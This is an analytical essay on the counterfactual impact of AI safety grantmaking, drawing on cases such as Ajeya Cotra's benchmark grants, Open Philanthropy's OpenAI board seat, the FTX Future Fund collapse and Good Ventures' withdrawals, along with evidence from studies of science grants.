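The clearest example of one person's views shaping what got funded is Ajeya Cotra's request for proposals on benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and spent more than six years there, mainly on research, before making her first grant. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, hundreds of people its foundation had promised money feared they would never get it or would have to give it back. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for grants, and Cotra made about 50 in six weeks.

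She told 80,000 Hours that the experience left her wanting better reasons for technical grants. She said most of the organisation's decisions between 2015 and 2022 had depended on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted an account of how each line of research would help prevent an AI takeover, and answers to the obvious objections. She took over the technical portfolio in late 2023 because everyone who had worked on it had left, some for the FTX Foundation.

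At first Cotra compromised by using the usual rules of thumb to deal fairly quickly with renewals and applications from people the organisation already knew, and keeping the deeper approach for a programme of her own. Through that programme she asked for benchmarks that test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions. She wanted early warning because it was unclear at the time how soon agents would become useful or dangerous.

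Her request was much narrower than the organisation's earlier ones. She listed the properties of a good benchmark, gave examples of good and bad ones, and designed an application form that asked for the details she cared about. Above all, she pushed applicants to make their tasks harder and more realistic. The request led to $25 million in grants. A broader companion request sought evidence ranging from randomised trials to surveys, and led to another $2–3 million.

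A replacement probably wouldn't have done the same thing. Cotra wrote her managers a long memo, hoping they would argue with her about it. They were somewhat sceptical and didn't have time to argue, but they let her go ahead. A more conventional grantmaker would probably have spread the money over more subjects. Some of the benchmark teams might still have found another funder, so Cotra's influence on what Open Philanthropy paid for is more certain than her influence on which benchmarks exist.

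Cotra also describes the best case against her approach, which is that she should have put far less effort into each grant and funded about twice the volume, picking the easiest good opportunities in ten different areas. Suppose the quick grants would have done one unit of good per million dollars, so $50 million would have done 50 units. Cotra spent $25 million and left the other $25 million for later. If the saved money eventually does 15 units of good, her grants needed to do 35 to match the quick ones, or 1.4 times as much per dollar. If the saved money does nothing, they needed to do twice as much per dollar.

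Cotra says that studying a subject changes her grant decisions in ways that can matter a great deal. Once she understands it, she can help researchers find the best version of their idea instead of accepting or rejecting the version they send. That is a good reason to expect better grants, but it doesn't show that they were 1.4 times better. She is "pretty happy" with how the benchmark grants turned out, but says her wider attempt to run the portfolio this way was "not a wild success".

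Cotra struggled to hire people for a vision she hadn't fully worked out, and she suspects she might have finished the benchmark grants faster alone. Her programme was hard to expand because it depended on qualities that were hard to find in anyone else. She went on sabbatical in September 2024, and the technical team's giving more than tripled the following year. The team had also grown, and a larger total doesn't show that the grants were better, though a sceptic could still take the increase as support for the high-volume approach.

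A senior person's tastes can have an even larger effect. Cotra says that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the AI work before he left, wanted the organisation to develop its own detailed views on AI. She thinks that under different leaders it would probably have paid outside institutes to do most of that research.

### The board seat at OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to gain influence, rather than to increase OpenAI's budget. The agreement gave it a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, which Karnofsky took. He has since said that OpenAI has done both good and harm, and that its overall effect is highly debatable. He also argues that critics should judge the grant separately from the company, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

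The $30 million may have been the least important part of the grant to OpenAI. One critic argued that the grant could have done net harm even if it contributed only 0.001% to the race to build more powerful AI. If that means bringing dangerous AI forward by 0.001% of a ten-year period, it would arrive 53 minutes sooner. A defender replied that this would be well worth it if the grant made OpenAI even 5% more focused on safety, though the true acceleration might be far greater than 0.001%. Another donor or investor might also have supplied the money, in which case it made almost no difference, good or bad.

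The grant may also have encouraged people to work at OpenAI by making it look like a respectable choice for anyone worried about AI. The same defender guessed that people with such worries had sped up AI progress by six months to three years by working there, but that their influence and safety research probably made up for it. He didn't think most of them worked there because of the grant. If they sped up AI by one year and the grant accounts for 5% of that, its effect through people would be about 18 days, hundreds of times the effect that the critic attributed to the money. Both numbers are guesses, but an assessment of the grant should consider its effect on where people worked as well as the $30 million.

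The board seat is the part of the grant that another funder was least likely to reproduce, because an ordinary donor might have given the same money without asking for a say in safety decisions. Supporters credit the seat with increasing OpenAI's emphasis on alignment. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on alignment over the next four years, and one supporter took this as proof that the grant had succeeded. But if the computing power used for training kept growing about fourfold a year, as another commenter expected, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of a year's supply by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the alignment work within a year of the promise.

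In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. One observer had said the grant might prove a major blunder or one of the best decisions ever made, and these events didn't settle which it was. The link between the board seat Open Philanthropy obtained in 2017 and the vote six years later is also indirect. Open Philanthropy's influence might have made OpenAI safer for several years and then provoked a backlash, but nobody can know what would have happened without Karnofsky on the board.

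The case for a large counterfactual impact is strongest for the board seat, but it is unclear whether that impact was good. A grantmaker who can say "it wouldn't have happened without us" hasn't necessarily done good. One who negotiates an unusual deal is harder to replace than one who writes an ordinary cheque, and bears more of the responsibility if the deal goes wrong.

### Whose idea was it?

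Several of the most successful projects began with the grantee's idea. Students thought up MATS, Hoogland's team proposed developmental interpretability, and ChinaTalk was already publishing. Their grantmakers showed judgement in recognising and funding good projects early, but they didn't identify a gap and look for a founder.

The fellowship and the benchmarks are better examples of active grantmaking. They show that a grantmaker can get an organisation to do a new kind of work and draw researchers to a subject by describing exactly what she wants. Other grantmakers have gone further. According to 80,000 Hours, one travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave his corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. It seems very unlikely that he would have made this move without the grantmaker's involvement.

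Getting a project started answers only the first half of Scher's question. Hazell's account ends when the fellowship begins, and Cotra judges her own benchmarks favourably without comparing them with the grants she gave up. The OpenAI deal was the most ambitious of these examples of active grantmaking, and informed people still disagree about whether it helped. These cases show that active grantmaking can change what gets done. The evidence that it does more good than quickly funding strong applicants is much weaker, because lists of successes leave out failed searches and founders who would have been better off elsewhere.

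### Can grantmakers learn who is good at it?

A funder that makes many risky grants will have some successes to describe even if it chooses badly. Suppose 20 grantmakers each make ten grants, and every grant has a 5% chance of becoming a famous success whoever picks it. On average, the funder will have ten successes. About 12 of the grantmakers will have none, and about two will have more than one and look gifted, although all 20 are equally good.

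Outsiders can't check the sensitive successes that Hazell mentions, and funders may be just as reluctant to discuss sensitive failures. Berger accepts part of this problem. He argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the potential benefits of high-risk grants can more than make up for "the lack of learning and adjustment over time". His argument may justify making the grants, but it doesn't help a funder decide which staff should make them.

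One critic has argued that AI safety grantmakers started with little relevant experience and can't learn much from experience on the job. In mid-2025 he checked the careers of grantmaking staff at five major funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and found nobody working on AI safety who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders grew out of. Several of the funders had declined to fund his own advocacy group, so he was hardly neutral, but anyone can check his claim about careers. That claim is now slightly out of date, because Coefficient Giving hired Samantha Wright from another foundation in 2026.

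His argument about learning is more serious. A funder of malaria programmes can see whether malaria declines, notice which grants worked and gradually improve its methods, even if its staff start out knowing very little. A funder of a paper on AI governance can count citations, but these are weak evidence of whether the paper made a catastrophe less likely. The only final outcome may be whether a disaster happens, and by the time anyone knows, it will be too late to learn from it. Years of experience could therefore make grantmakers more confident without making them better at choosing grants.

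The critic recommends written scoring rules, like those he used when he ran funding rounds for homelessness services. In one example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. A grantmaker could still overrule the score, but would have to explain why. One AI safety grantmaker objected that groups would do things just to raise their scores, such as arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that funders could score the quality of meetings too.

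Scoring rules would probably make decisions more consistent, and they would make it harder to favour a friend's project without noticing. But they wouldn't solve the critic's own problem. Points for apartments are useful because an apartment houses someone, whereas nobody knows how many meetings with congressional staff, if any, reduce the risk from AI. Similarly, experience at an ordinary foundation could teach someone to run a fair process and manage grantees well, but not which research will matter in ten years.

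He also understates how much grantmakers can learn. Within two years a funder can usually see whether a founder hired good people, whether a fellowship filled its places and whether a research idea held up in its first tests, as developmental interpretability seems to have done. These results test the judgements about people and plans that make up much of a grantmaker's job, though they don't measure how much a grant reduced risk.

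Funders already produce some of the records they would need to compare grantmakers. Longview says its recommendations include numerical predictions of key outcomes. At the Long-Term Future Fund, several managers may score the same application from −5 to +5, and the average score decides whether it gets money. Either could check whose predictions came true. The comparison would be fairest if it also covered applicants whom one manager wanted to fund and the others rejected, because a manager who is right only about projects everyone liked has added very little.

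## What happened when funding was refused or withdrawn

If funders can easily replace one another, a project dropped by one should soon get a similar amount from another. Outsiders can check this against two large withdrawals. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, and Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024.

Counting which projects survived can miss some effects of losing or being refused funding. A project may carry on at half its size, or lose its best people while it looks for money. Replacement funding may also be money that another project would have received.

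### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund, part of FTX's philanthropic arm, launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022) describes two main methods, an open call for applications and a regranting programme. The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022).

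That was a large sum for the field. According to *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023), Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022, and up to then about 30% of its money had gone to longtermist work, which includes AI safety and preventing pandemics. If the share was similar in 2022, it gave about $200 million to such work that year. The Future Fund had awarded most of that amount in seven months.

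On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably not honour its commitments. The published totals don't separate money paid from money promised, so it is unclear how much promised money went unpaid. FTX's new managers also asked recipients of its payments to return them, and the University of Toronto prepared to give back nearly $500,000 (Brownell 2023, *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*).

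Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge and was relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none and left the next day (Howcroft 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

Larger organisations coped better. The news organisation ProPublica had received only the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, but it told staff it would use other resources to continue the work. The Future Fund had awarded $15 million to Longview, which is still one of the main grantmakers in AI safety. Both organisations had other supporters, while Kettnaker was depending on one grant. His case doesn't show how common his situation was, since Howcroft was writing about people the collapse had hurt.

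Open Philanthropy made many of the emergency grants. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited people working on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism to apply, but said applications would be judged by the usual standard and did not guarantee funding. Cotra's 50 or so grants in six weeks came out of this effort. Open Philanthropy records a total of $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans, enough to support seven or eight people for a year at $100,000 each.

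One grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of students had probably received between $10,000 and $50,000 each from the Future Fund. Even 200 students at the bottom of that range would have received $2 million in total. The comparison is rough, because the grantee was guessing from online groups, some students may not have needed new money, and Open Philanthropy lists its grants to organisations separately. But the emergency money probably did not replace everything individuals lost.

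Open Philanthropy and a small charity called Nonlinear also looked for new donors to take over stranded projects. The Future Fund's former staff no longer had money to give, but they still knew the projects and advised Open Philanthropy on the search.

### What the rescuer gave up

Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, partly because Meta's share price fell. In November, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new longtermist commitments, except for urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet its bar. So the chance that another funder would pay, p in the funging formula, fell when grantees most needed one.

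Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for longtermist grants. Staff sorted nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-linked funders, into ranked tiers. They decided to fund anything as good as the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist spending would have qualified for the top four tiers and about 70% for the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have met the new bar.

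If Open Philanthropy had been spending $100 million on such grants, $55 million of them would have met the new bar, leaving $45 million for projects that FTX had dropped and for new applicants. Each former FTX grantee it funded would then have displaced a slightly weaker project that Open Philanthropy used to support.

Karnofsky attributes the higher bar to FTX's collapse, the fall in the stock market and growth in the number of good applicants. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. The staff sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, so many projects probably shrank rather than closed.

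If a similar collapse happened in 2026, Coefficient Giving could afford to take on far more of the stranded projects than it could after FTX, but its staff would have to find time to examine them. Cotra's six weeks suggest that they could do this in an emergency, at least for small grants. Replacement after FTX was patchy largely because money was short, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if funders had plenty of money but too few staff.

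### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It didn't publish a list, but readers of a post about the decision (Berger 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*) named wild animal welfare, the welfare of shrimp and other invertebrates, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could matter morally. Most of this isn't AI safety, but the funder and its adviser were the same as for AI safety grants.

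When a funder leaves, others may conclude that the work was poor. Good Ventures tried to prevent this by saying that its decision was "not reflective of the value of their work". Moskovitz wrote in the comments that every additional area took energy, attention and political influence as well as money. He was also not convinced that insects deserved the money more than chickens, cows or pigs. So the exit was some evidence about quality, but much weaker evidence than if Good Ventures had dropped projects for bad results.

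The Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, replaced much of the lost animal welfare money. It made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer fund. The table draws on *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, written for potential donors to Wild Animal Initiative, and on answers to the Effective Altruism Forum question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

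| Grantee | What it was losing | Replacement reported in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | $2 million a year, about half its budget | About $1 million, for the second half of 2026 |
| New York University's wild animal programme | About $200,000 a year | The same rate, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding | About one more year |
| Rethink Priorities, a research group | Support for work on invertebrates, wild animals and digital minds | Insect work through 2026, with no secure funding for the rest |
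| Scientists studying insect welfare | Several grants | Part of the money, through a new foundation |
| Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers | Grants for work with school students | No new funder |

The larger animal charities quickly found replacements for nearly all of the withdrawn funding. Wild Animal Initiative's existing grant ran until June 2026, and The Navigation Fund promised to cover the gap well over a year before then.

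Wild Animal Initiative still thought it would probably cut its budget by 40%, mostly by giving 50–80% less to academic researchers. The replacement funding would last only until the end of 2026, and the charity thought it had a less than 50% chance of getting more after 2027. It also didn't want to depend on a single funder again. A grantee can therefore end up doing less even when temporary funding replaces all the money it is about to lose.

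The charity had also hoped that Open Philanthropy would increase its support and help start new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. The Navigation Fund didn't plan any further grants for wild animals until at least 2027. Projects that never started aren't counted as losses from a withdrawal, so the table probably understates the damage. It also leaves out whatever The Navigation Fund would otherwise have done with its money.

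Replacement funding was weaker for digital minds, the area closest to AI safety. Rethink Priorities said it had raised some money but had no long-term commitments. In October 2025, about 16 months after the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds and would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Good Ventures may turn out to be the most important source of new funding for digital minds, but anyone who left the field in the meantime may not return.

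Good Ventures withdrew its money, but Open Philanthropy's grantmakers kept their jobs and could look for other donors. Berger and his colleagues were already talking to some when the withdrawal became public. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that the organisation began working at scale with other funders in 2024 and had "a surprising degree of early success". Grantmakers who know an area well can therefore still be useful to it after their main funder leaves, if another donor trusts them.

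### Lightcone and the missing funders

Lightcone Infrastructure runs the event venue Lighthaven and LessWrong, a website where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, says that Open Philanthropy stopped funding all of its work except LessWrong about a year before the 2024 announcement. He had waited six months for an answer, and says Open Philanthropy's staff never asked how much money he needed.

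Lightspeed Grants was one of the projects affected. Habryka was building it so that more donors besides Tallinn could fund important work, but he largely stopped working on it. If it would have attracted even one large donor, the refusal also deprived the field of a possible replacement for Open Philanthropy.

A commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for a system that distributed his money, and Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's decision wasn't crazy. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy's staff might have discouraged attempts to find other donors, and accepted much of the responsibility for the time lost. Nobody knows whether Lightspeed would have found new donors, but its case is a reason not to treat the number of other funders as fixed, because a dominant funder can influence it.

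Habryka later said that Open Philanthropy had cut Lightcone off entirely. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public list of its regrantors' grants, shows that four of them gave Lightcone $135,000 in the cycle that began in April 2025, out of $238,000 that Lightcone raised on the site. Two of the four said that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders, though both also disclosed connections with it. Manifund's figures don't include money Lightcone raised elsewhere, so they can't show how much of the lost funding it replaced.

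Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget, although he had meant to spend the budget on individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. His gift may have used money that would otherwise have gone to a young researcher. Few donors who step in after a withdrawal say openly what their gifts displaced, which is one reason the full effect of a withdrawal is so hard to add up.

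Apart Research, a training and research group, appealed urgently for support because its funding would end in June 2025. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $100,000 from one regrantor, Richard Ngo. The other three regrantors gave about $15,000 between them. This is good evidence that one person's decision mattered, but not proof, because the others may have given less once they saw that he had covered most of the appeal.

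A Manifund team member said in 2024 that the organization had never received money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, possibly because its work was at first too hard for outsiders to understand. Manifund has still distributed $5.1 million through its regrantors.

### A fund that outlived its replacements

In January 2022 there was serious talk of closing the Long-Term Future Fund and having another organisation do its main work. One of the fund's managers recalled this almost three years later and said that many of the proposed replacements had never appeared, while others had closed quickly or done a narrower job than planned.

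The manager argued that nobody else did the same mix of work on a reasonable scale. The fund gave small grants to technical researchers outside the big AI companies, helped people move into the field and supported odd projects that other funders found too risky for their reputations. Open Philanthropy mostly made grants in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Some government and company programmes were short-lived, and Manifund couldn't promise that anyone with money would look at a particular proposal. Other funders who were interested in a new area might take 6 to 24 months to start funding it.

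This was a fundraising appeal for well over $1 million a year, so the manager had good reason to make the fund sound irreplaceable. But the manager conceded that other organisations had taken over part of the fund's work. Training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot Impact now helped many beginners, and AI companies and governments were more willing to hire junior people. The fund therefore planned to pay for fewer early career changes.

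The lack of replacements is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fund never closed. Applicants could still apply to the original, so people had less reason to start a substitute and donors had less reason to back one. If the original had shut down in 2022, some of the proposed replacements might have gone ahead. Still, what happened suggests that applicants would have had a difficult year or two before anything similar was ready.

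The fund also complements larger funders. According to the appeal, more than two-thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort apply to it for money, often with competitive applications. Coefficient Giving helps pay for their training, but some may leave the field if nobody pays for the months between the fellowship and a job. In that case, the value of the larger grant depends partly on the smaller ones.

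The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2024. Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants, averaging about $14,000, in the cycle that began in April 2025. Many paid for the kinds of thing the appeal describes, including a three-month career change, travel to conferences and an AI safety musical. The Long-Term Future Fund still takes applications in 2026, but the *ai safety funder bulletin* warns that it may pay late, which may be little better than a refusal for an applicant with rent to pay.

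### Asking the people who lost money

The forum question about Good Ventures asked organisations whether they had lost funding because of the shift and whether they had replaced it. Four organisations answered for themselves, and another reader described Lightcone's position. None of the four reported a full and lasting replacement.

The sample is tiny and the organisations chose whether to reply. They were told that their answers could help donors find funding gaps, so those with unfilled gaps had more reason to reply than those that had easily found new money. This makes replacement funding look rarer than it was. On the other hand, a group that had closed might have had nobody left to answer. Someone at Wild Animal Initiative also understood that at least one charity didn't want to be publicly associated with The Navigation Fund's rescue.

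Asking individuals what they would have done without a grant raises similar problems. A grateful researcher may say she would have left the field when she would have found another funder within two months, while a confident one may say he would have carried on, forgetting that he had savings for only six weeks. Kettnaker's account is more useful because he did look for replacement funding, and people who have never had to can only guess how hard it would be.

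The Long-Term Future Fund's manager suggested that readers think of people they respect in AI safety, particularly junior ones, and search for their names together with the fund's. The manager believed that many of them owed a sizable part of their start to the fund. The search would probably turn up a lot of names, but it would count only the successes and give the fund full credit for people who would have entered the field anyway.

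A better check would include the people the fund turned down. If most of them are also working in AI safety two years later, the fund's grants changed less than the list of successes suggests. The fund has published descriptions of proposals it narrowly rejected, but without the applicants' names, so outsiders can't find out what those people did next. Its own staff could, much as economists have tracked scientists who narrowly missed a research grant.

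## Studies of science grants and venture capital

No study in AI safety has followed enough funded and refused applicants to measure the effect of one funding decision, let alone of one decision-maker. The field may be too small for such a study. If a grant raised the chance of some later success from 10% to 19%, a study would need about 240 funded and 240 refused applicants, all close to the funding bar, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coefficient Giving's technical team made a little over 200 grants in 2025, and many of those were probably far from the bar.

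Science agencies have decades of records ranking thousands of applicants, and venture capital investments eventually make or lose money. Researchers have used this data to study whether it matters who gets the money and who decides. Neither setting is much like AI safety, so the reasons for each result are often more useful than the number itself.

### Just above the line and just below it

People who win grants usually do better afterwards than people who don't, but many of them were stronger to begin with. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26% of those who won an early-career grant later won a more senior one, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap came from existing differences between the two groups, and only two or three points came from the grant.

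The near-miss comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, tries to isolate those two or three points.

1. Reviewers score every application, and the agency ranks them.
2. The agency funds applications from the top until the money runs out. Where the line falls depends on the budget, so luck largely decides which of two similar applicants ends up above it.
3. Researchers pick out the applicants just above and just below the line, and check that the two groups had similar records before the decision.
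4. They follow everyone in both groups for years, including people who never apply again.
5. If results jump at the line and don't jump between other neighbouring ranks, the grant probably caused the difference.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because following only the refused applicants who reapply can make it look as if failure improves scientists' work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared narrow losers who applied again later with narrow winners, and found that the losers' papers had more impact. The researchers who studied the 14 programmes found the same pattern, but the difference disappeared when they included people who had not reapplied. They suspect that refused scientists tend to reapply only when their work is going well, while winners reapply anyway. An AI safety funder that checked only on the refused applicants who came back would make the same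 mistake.

Agencies also fund some applicants out of rank order. Suppose an agency funds 80% of the applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below it, and the group above publishes 0.6 more papers per person. Crossing the line raises the chance of a grant by 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper. If an agency makes enough exceptions, the chance of a grant barely changes at the line, and the comparison reveals little about the effect of grants. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) warns that the method doesn't fit many science programmes and that researchers should be cautious about using it on US federal awards.

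Even a well-controlled comparison of applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff applies only to applicants near that cutoff. It can't show how the best applicant would have done without funding, or what would have happened to a project that nobody thought of proposing.

### One more paper for $1.7 million

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to about one additional publication over the next five years. This was a 7% increase, which implies that the scientists would have published about 14 papers without the grant.

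Jacob and Lefgren think a small effect is what one should expect in a competitive market for research funding, where a scientist who loses an NIH grant finds another source. They infer this replacement funding from the small effect and can't observe all of it. Some economists therefore say the study underestimates what research funding does. That's a fair point about funding in general, but a grantmaker wants to know what her own refusal would do, and that estimate should account for money the applicant would get elsewhere.

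How much a refused scientist loses depends on whether other funders replace the grant. If nine in ten replaced all of it and the tenth replaced none, an average loss of one paper would mean that the tenth lost ten. In a field where only three in ten could replace the money, the average loss would be seven papers. These proportions are invented, but they show why the 7% figure should not be applied to AI safety. An NIH applicant typically has a university post and several agencies to try, while an AI safety organisation that Coefficient Giving turns down may have nowhere else to ask for the same amount.

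The estimate also leaves out people who lost funding to a refused NIH applicant. If another funder turned someone away to support that applicant, the field lost the papers that person would have written with the money. In the funging formula, the near-miss comparison measures the effect on the project but not m, the value of what the other funder does with the money it saves. A grant could therefore have a tiny effect on the applicant but a much larger effect on science.

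### The first cheque and the second

The US Department of Energy gives small firms research grants in two stages. The Phase 1 award was $150,000 in recent years, and the Phase 2 award that follows is larger. Howell (2019) describes data on applications and rankings in two of the department's programmes from 1995 to 2013.

Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, reports that one of the smaller grants raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. The published version, Howell (2017), *Financing Innovation*, also reports large gains in patents and revenue, and stronger effects for firms that were shorter on money.

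On those figures, the department made about 11 awards, or about $1.7 million in grants if each award was $150,000, for every extra firm that raised venture capital. About ten of the 11 winners either would have raised it anyway or never did. Doubling a low chance is still a good result for a funder, but a program can do that even if most of its grants make no difference to whether the firm raises venture capital.

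The larger Phase 2 grants did far less than the Phase 1 grants. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research, reports no measurable effect from Phase 2 except slightly better patents. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2. Howell interprets this as adverse selection, which suggests that firms with better options tended to go elsewhere.

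Howell's Phase 1 estimate is probably the science-funding result that applies best to AI safety seed grants. The applicants were young organisations with little money, and the grants were about the size of the $143,200 that Manifund's regrantors gave the future founders of Timaeus. The Phase 2 result is a poor guide to AI safety, because an energy start-up that succeeds can move on to private investors, while most AI safety charities have to go back to philanthropists, often the funder that gave them their first grant. Refusing a second grant to a promising charity could close it, even though refusing one to a promising energy firm seems to have done little harm.

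A grant might also help by showing other funders that somebody competent has checked the project. Hoogland gave this as one reason why Manifund's early money helped his team. The evidence from firms is mostly against this idea. Howell thinks such a signal is unlikely to explain her results, and that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes. Santoleri and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a European scheme where some firms received a stamp of quality but no money. Those firms did no better afterwards, whereas firms that received money improved on many measures.

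AI safety funders know each other and read each other's reasoning, so a grantmaker's endorsement might influence them more than official approval influences an investor. Still, a grantmaker who claims credit for her grantee's later funding should probably base the claim on the work her money paid for.

### Refused applicants who stop applying

In the Netherlands, one government scheme is the main source of funding for young scientists. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed recent PhDs who applied to it for an early-career grant of €250,000. The scheme suits the method unusually well because it has a strict cutoff, with every winner scoring higher than every loser. The table compares applicants within two ranks of the cutoff.

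| | Narrowly refused | Narrowly funded |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the scheme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had collected more than twice as much from the main Dutch and European competitions as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. But they had not published more or received more citations.

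Part of the gap arose because the earlier losers applied less often for the mid-career grant, though they were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad. Among those who did apply, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the earlier losers. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, about 18% of them would have won instead of 26%, so the extra applications explain up to half of the gap.

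In the study of 14 programmes, the effect near the line was much smaller and statistically weak, but it again seemed to come mostly from winners applying more often, and reviewers didn't give them higher scores. A 2026 study of British medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that early grants led to more research income later. They made no other overall difference to academic output, though women who won did gain citations. So the finding that early grants lead to later funding holds up fairly well, but the Dutch estimate of the effect's size is probably too high for other places.

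Bol and colleagues suggest telling refused applicants how close they came, a remedy that costs almost nothing. It may help even more in AI safety, where a discouraged applicant can often take a well-paid software job. A grantmaker who tells an applicant that they were close and should reapply in the spring could keep them in the field without funding them, and this effect would not appear in a list of her grants.

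The publication figures don't rule out an effect of early grants on research, because a grant can change what people work on without changing how many papers they write. For a field that is trying to attract people, the subject of their work matters more than the number of papers. A Dutch biologist who was refused a grant probably went on publishing biology. A physicist who can't get money to study AI safety may go on publishing physics, and AI safety would then lose a researcher without any drop in the number of papers.

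### Why the estimates are so far apart

The number of other funders explains much of the difference in results between the NIH scientists and the energy start-ups. The scientists could apply to other agencies. A firm with an untested technology had no prototype to show investors, so the grant paid for the prototype it needed to raise money elsewhere.

Career stage matters for a similar reason. An early grant can affect whether someone has a research career, whereas people with a track record can use it to find other support and rarely change profession after a refusal. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) examined people who applied for NIH training fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and found that a fellowship made them more likely to win research funding from the agency later.

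But the Dutch winners were early in their careers and had few alternative funders, and their measured output still didn't rise. Presumably many of the losers found university jobs that let them continue their research. A grant's effect seems to depend on whether the applicant has some acceptable way to continue without it, such as another funder, a salary or savings.

By that standard, refusing a new AI safety organisation with no other backer should matter more than refusing an NIH applicant. Refusing a researcher who already has a paid job in AI safety may matter very little. New funders would gradually make refusals in the field matter less, as at the NIH, but only if they had staff to review the projects that others turned down.

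### The same proposals, different reviewers

So far we have examined whether grant decisions matter. But if any competent person would have made the same decision, its importance is not evidence of the individual grantmaker's value.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers didn't agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

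Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes that the NIH had eventually funded all the applications in the study, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers were therefore trying to separate excellent proposals from good ones, and might have agreed much more if some had been bad. A larger experiment only partly supports this explanation. In it, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down, and agreement was still low.

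Reviewers seem to agree more easily about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81–82% of the time, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise didn't improve agreement. Some of that difference is arithmetic, since two people who reject most applications at random will also agree on most of their rejections. Still, the pattern fits reports from AI safety grantmakers that careful people often disagree about whether a plausible proposal meets the bar.

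*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, found high agreement between the experts who judged proposals for European Union research fellowships and training networks, even before the experts discussed them. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal deserves between 85 and 95 points out of 100, two reviewers will give similar scores even if they disagree about which proposal is better, and when money is short, the ranking determines which proposals get funded.

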